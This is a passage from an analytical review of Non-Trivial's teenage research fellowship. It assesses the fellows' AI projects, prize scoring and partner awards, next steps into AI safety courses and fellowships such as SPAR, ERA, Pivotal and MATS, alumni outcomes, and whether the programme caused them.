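The robot also avoids cells whose reward is uncertain. One version subtracts the variance (how spread out the possible rewards are) from the average reward. If a cell is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6, its average is 5 and its variance is 1, so it counts as 4. A cell equally likely to be worth 0 or 12 has a higher average of 6, but its variance is 36, so it counts as −30 and the robot avoids it.

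The program nearly reached the best possible performance after about 30 updates, compared with about 50 for the earlier method. When Liampas added unfamiliar features with each new batch of environments, the program needed about 40 updates, and the cautious robot had roughly half the variance of an incautious one. However, the cautious robot earned less reward until the program had found the right weights.

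This is a better experiment than the parliament's, with a sensible baseline and several versions of the method. But the program answered the questions itself, using the correct reward function, and real people are less consistent. Liampas acknowledged this and proposed an interactive version for people to use. The project's theory of change also claims that the work would reduce the risk of human extinction, which an experiment on a small grid could not come close to testing.

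### How much fits into eight weeks

All three projects had a clear question and a first attempt at an answer by the end of the Fellowship. Eight weeks was enough time to read the main papers and design a policy or build a small simulation on a home computer, but not to train the parliament's delegates or survey companies that have good reasons to keep their security private. It also leaves little time for outside experts to criticise a draft and for participants to redo the work. The 12-week programme for research scholars, which Borderless says includes training in data analysis and academic writing, looks better suited to producing a publishable paper.

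Fellows' AI work after 2023 is much harder to examine. The AI projects under Non-Trivial's tag on the EA Forum all date from 2023. For 2026, Non-Trivial offered prospective visitors tentative line-ups for Demo Day, but its later summary of the year omits the projects' names, the winners and how many of the 125 completed projects were about AI. The alignment algorithm and the interpretability method that recruiters advertised to students in Puerto Rico are known only from brief descriptions.

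Non-Trivial also mentions alumni who have published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, but doesn't name a paper. That could be an excellent result, but the work may have appeared in the separate track for high-school projects that NeurIPS ran in 2024, and it may have had nothing to do with safety or the Fellowship. Non-Trivial and Leaf list AI legislation signed into state law among their alumni's achievements, but name neither the state nor the bill.

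### Scores and partner awards

For the first Fellowship, McIntyre said prizes would go to the projects that had made the most progress, showed the most promise and were best presented. A proposal that nobody had yet adopted could do well on all three criteria. By 2024, staff were scoring projects out of 10 under the cause-agnostic rubric, with advice from subject experts.

Non-Trivial has not said whether the share of projects scoring above 8 rose from 18% to its 30% target in 2025, or what the share was in 2026. A rise would be welcome but ambiguous, because staff trying to reach a target for high scores shouldn't also give the scores. Non-Trivial recruited outside scorers in 2026, which reduces that problem, but a changing group of volunteers may make scores harder to compare between years.

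Eight organisations sponsored that year's topic awards, and four of them work mainly on AI. METR tests what frontier models can do on their own, MATS pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, BlueDot runs courses, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is a think tank. The other four were 80,000 Hours, the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub and two animal charities, Faunalytics and Animal Charity Evaluators.

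The $7,000 for these awards averages $875 per partner, while projects on any subject could compete for the $42,000 in scholarships. If the partners' awards were equal, only about 7% of the prize money was reserved for the four AI organisations' topics. In 2023 one team won $17,000, part of it from a competition open only to AI governance projects, so the financial reason to choose AI is now much weaker. The partners also promised the winners many hours of mentoring, which could easily be worth more than $875 to a teenager who wants to work in the field.

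## Routes from Non-Trivial into AI safety courses, fellowships and jobs

Only a few winners got mentoring from partner organisations in 2026. Other alumni are more likely to hear about a next step by email or on Discord. Non-Trivial and Leaf keep a database of what former participants have gone on to do, and organisations recruiting university students or exceptional beginners can ask them for candidates. Non-Trivial and Leaf had made more than 1,500 individual referrals in 2026 by late summer, and posts in their alumni Discord groups led to hundreds more.

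Other programmes want referrals. Pivotal, a research fellowship in London, offers $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it then accepts (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026, *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*). But Non-Trivial and Leaf don't say how many of their referrals led to an application or a place. They also report a combined total, so the number for Non-Trivial's own fellows is unknown.

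The application forms reach far more people. Applicants can use them to sign up for newsletters from outside organisations such as 80,000 Hours, and six of these organisations have gained more than 15,000 subscriptions in total this way. Someone who chose all six would count six times, so the number of people could be as low as 2,500. The 15,000 subscriptions also cover both Non-Trivial and Leaf, whose three main intakes in 2026 drew 11,304 applications. Most of those applications were unsuccessful, so many of the subscribers are probably teenagers who never took part in either organisation's selective programmes. Non-Trivial and Leaf's own monthly newsletters get over 2,000 clicks a month on opportunities.

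Some young people also get their first job in the field from the programmes. Non-Trivial and Leaf have given 42 young adults staff roles, and many of them then used the experience to get a position, or a better one, elsewhere. At least one early fellow returned to Non-Trivial as an intern.

### Courses and small grants

BlueDot's courses are the easiest next step. One of them, *The Future of AI*, is free, takes 90 minutes and has no application or prerequisites. It is an introduction for the general public, so a fellow who has spent eight weeks on an AI project would probably learn little from it.

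BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* is a better match. It is also free and takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. In each of the six units, participants read and write for two or three hours, then spend two hours discussing the material with about eight others and an expert. They need to know roughly how language models learn from data, which a separate two-hour course covers. BlueDot designed the longer course for researchers, engineers, and students or recent graduates of top universities, but encourages people who don't quite fit to apply. BlueDot gives no minimum age for either course.

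A fellow with an unfinished project could also apply for money. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* offers up to $20,000 for work on AI safety or biosecurity. The application takes 15 minutes, and applicants get a decision in about five days. BlueDot has awarded $4.3 million in 1,359 grants, an average of about $3,200. The money can pay for computing, travel or the applicant's time. The 2023 winners did not carry out their security survey because they lacked the time.

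BlueDot favours grant applicants who have taken its courses or are already active in the field. It can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including China and India. It states no minimum age. Some alumni of Non-Trivial and Leaf have won these grants, but their ages are not public, so a 16-year-old would need to ask whether BlueDot can pay a minor.

### University groups and part-time research

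Many universities have an AI safety group, where students usually read papers together, meet researchers and find collaborators. Kairos, a non-profit that supports these groups, runs Pathfinder, a semester-long programme that provides funding and pairs student organisers with mentors. Kairos recruited mentors for the current semester through *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder (Fall '26)!*. In autumn 2025, it supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries. A former fellow whose university has no group could start one, as some alumni have done.

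Kairos also runs SPAR, which is probably the most natural next step after the Fellowship. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* describes three months of remote research with a professional mentor, for 5 to 20 hours a week, ending with its own Demo Day. Undergraduates can apply, and many participants have never done research before, though mentors often look for a background in a subject such as computer science, law or economics. SPAR states no minimum age. It also advertises no stipend, so the work is probably unpaid.

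The 2023 winners could have continued their work almost directly at SPAR. In spring 2026 SPAR listed 137 projects, including several on securing model weights. One was to help write a standard for protecting AI data centres against attacks by nation states. Another was to build a prototype for using frontier models on an air-gapped system, which is close to a question the winners had left open.

Getting a place can be hard. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that the most popular project in autumn 2025 received 249 applications, while the whole round had 309 participants. SPAR advises people to choose projects that match their existing skills and to consider less popular ones. An 18-year-old who programs well may therefore have a better chance on an unglamorous coding project than on a broad question about the future of AI.

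### Full-time fellowships

The next step up is a full-time fellowship, where participants move to a research centre and work with a mentor for about three months. ERA is based in Cambridge, Pivotal in London, and MATS mainly in Berkeley, California. The table gives the terms of the most recently advertised rounds. The ERA and MATS rounds start in January 2027, and Pivotal's ran in summer 2026.

| | ERA | Pivotal | MATS |
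|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 9 weeks | 10 to 12 weeks |
| Stipend | £10,000 | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows | $19,200 |
| Housing | Covered | £2,000 towards it | Covered |
| Possible extension | 6 months or more | Up to 6 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Minimum age | None stated for 2027; 18 in 2024 | 18 | 18 by the start date |

ERA welcomes people at any career stage, but its current pages don't mention age. Its 2024 call for applications excluded anyone who would be under 18 on 1 July. That rule may well still apply, since a residential programme for minors would need far more supervision.

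MATS, Pivotal and ERA don't require a degree. MATS accepts people with no experience in AI safety, and according to Häberli and colleagues, Pivotal's past fellows have included first-year undergraduates. But young applicants compete with people who know much more. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* profiles 30 people and describes only three as undergraduates. Most of the others had graduate degrees or careers, and they included a former US diplomat and a man who had spent 13 years at Meta. Pivotal typically accepts about 3% of applicants.

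Non-Trivial alumni may have an advantage at the start of the MATS application process, which includes a 20-minute reasoning test on numbers, probability and spatial problems. Those who got into Non-Trivial by solving puzzles should do very well on this test. Puzzle scores won't help much with the later stages, when some applicants take a coding assessment of three to five hours and mentors may add their own interviews and work tests.

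### Finishing at 16 and finishing at 19

Consider two fellows who presented at Demo Day in August 2026, one aged 16 and the other 19 and about to start university.

The 19-year-old was old enough for every option and could have applied for a full-time fellowship straight away. MATS closed its applications on 6 September, 24 days after Demo Day ended, and ERA on 13 September, 31 days after. However, both fellowships start in January, in the middle of the academic year. MATS sometimes lets exceptionally strong candidates work 20 hours a week instead of 40, but most first-year students would have to interrupt their degree.

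A slower route would suit this fellow better. They could join a university group in the autumn and do a SPAR project in the spring, if SPAR keeps to its usual calendar. They could then apply for a summer fellowship such as Pivotal's, whose 2026 dates (29 June to 28 August) fell within most universities' holidays. By then the fellow would have two research projects to show a mentor.

The 16-year-old can take BlueDot's short course now and apply for the longer one, although most other participants would be older. A rapid grant is possible but uncertain. University groups are mostly for students at the university, and SPAR describes its intake as starting with undergraduates, so neither is a realistic option for someone still at school. Pivotal and MATS are closed to the fellow until they turn 18, in one to two years, and ERA probably is too. A 14-year-old fellow has to wait three to four years.

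AI changes a lot in two years. The 2023 winners found that many details of their proposal were out of date after five months. But a 16-year-old can use the two years to learn mathematics and programming, which stay useful much longer than knowledge of current policy. The lack of supervision is a worse problem. Until university, a teenager who wants to continue a research project will mostly have to find a mentor without a programme's help.

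Even after winning the Fellowship, the 2023 winner who had switched plans from cybersecurity and finance to AI safety was still publicly looking for mentors in technical safety or policy when the team published its proposal in January 2024. Partners added this sort of mentoring to the prizes in 2026. In a comment under Non-Trivial's job advertisement, the winner said the Fellowship had shown them that nothing stopped them from contributing already, and that they were continuing with projects in AI information security. They also said it had greatly increased their confidence, and they particularly valued the feedback from McIntyre and the facilitators.

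### Where alumni have ended up

Non-Trivial and Leaf have mapped the paths of more than 500 of their recent alumni combined. At least 40 alumni have had a named role in an effective altruism or AI safety organisation. If all 40 are among the 500, that is about 8%.

The share among all alumni is probably lower. The two organisations produced 809 graduates in 2026 alone (684 from Leaf and 125 fellows), so they have probably mapped fewer than half of all their graduates. Someone with a public position is also easier to find than someone studying chemistry. But many alumni are still at school and have had no chance to take such a role, so the share could rise as they get older.

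"Role" here includes staff jobs, places on fellowships and organising a student group. A researcher at Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, would count once, as would a first-year student who runs a discussion group at Bristol or someone who spent five hours a week on a SPAR project.

It is also impossible to work out how many of the 40 work on AI, because Non-Trivial and Leaf give no number for each organisation. The list of employers includes the campaign group PauseAI and the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI, but also SecureBio, which works on biosecurity, ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge money to charity. Even knowing someone's organisation may not show whether they work on AI, since SPAR and MATS both now offer biosecurity projects.

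The most striking achievement on the list is alumni's work on a state AI law. The law is unnamed, so an outsider can't check what the alumni contributed or whether it concerned AI safety. American states have passed AI laws on many other subjects, such as faked images of election candidates.

Non-Trivial was clearer about whom an earlier survey covered. It contacted 176 fellows from 2022 and 2023 and 278 finalists from 2024, who had taken the introductory programme, and received 164 responses (36%). The survey found some promising alumni who credited Non-Trivial with helping them have more impact. Non-Trivial did not publish how many, but offered to share their stories on request.

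### Whether Non-Trivial made the difference

All these people might have done just as well without Non-Trivial. In its review of 2024, Non-Trivial reported that its fellows averaged 1560 on the SAT, the American university entrance test, compared with 1550 for Harvard students. About 57% of the fellows who reported a university place were going to an Ivy League university or one of the world's top ten. The teenagers Non-Trivial finds are exceptional, so they were likely to get into excellent universities anyway, and some of those universities have AI safety groups that would have welcomed them.

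Another problem is that 290 people didn't answer the survey. Suppose, for illustration, that half of those who answered had credited Non-Trivial with changing their plans. The true share could then be anywhere from 18%, if none of the others felt that way, to 82%, if all of them did. The lower end seems more realistic, because people who liked a programme are more likely to answer its survey.

The review's comparison of fellows with finalists is weak evidence that the Fellowship helped people get into top universities. Of the 2024 fellows who had a university place, 43% were going to a top university by Non-Trivial's definition, compared with 20% of the finalists (four out of 20). But the finalist group was small, and the fellows already had higher SAT scores (1558 on average, against 1533). Non-Trivial had picked the stronger candidates, who would probably have done better even if the Fellowship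 had taught them nothing.

Drawing lots among borderline candidates would allow a much fairer comparison. If Non-Trivial had 20 places left and 40 applicants it could hardly tell apart, it could choose 20 at random and follow all 40 for several years. But if 8% of fellows and 4% of the others eventually took a role in the field, Non-Trivial would need about 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly four years' worth of fellows, even if it assigned every place by lot. A smaller trial could still measure earlier changes, such as what people choose to study.

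Non-Trivial says it is too early to judge its impact, because participants usually need several years before they can help solve the problems they study, and it wrote the review only two years after its first programme. In the meantime, it looks at whether exceptional people apply, whether they find the programmes valuable, and whether successful alumni attribute some of their impact to Non-Trivial. It would be silly to judge a course for 16-year-olds by how many of them have jobs in AI safety at 18, but only the third of these measures addresses whether Non-Trivial caused any impact. The first is about selection and the second is mostly about satisfaction. Häberli and colleagues, whose own programme received high ratings, warn that such scores are easy to game and aren't the same as research impact.

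The 2023 winner listed their change of plans, from cybersecurity to the security of AI companies, under "counterfactual impact". They know best what they had planned before, but the move was fairly short and they might have made it later anyway. A donor who had met fellows and finalists through work at 80,000 Hours said that Non-Trivial seemed to have been either their first contact with effective altruism or their first meaningful chance to apply it. This suggests that the organisation reaches people early, although the alumni who come into contact with 80,000 Hours are the ones it is most likely to have influenced.

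Open Philanthropy's estimate that Non-Trivial met its cost-effectiveness bar deserves more weight, partly because funders can ask for information that the public never sees. Open Philanthropy's grantmaker for Non-Trivial also called the programme's niche "pretty neglected", which implies that many of these teenagers would not easily have found a substitute. But the estimate is not public, and the bar was for "this kind of outreach work", so meeting it doesn't mean that Non-Trivial did more good than spending the same money on AI safety research.

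This question should become easier to answer over time. The first Fellowship began in winter 2022, so some of its participants are now finishing university and choosing their first jobs. Non-Trivial could survey them again, along with the applicants it narrowly rejected that year.
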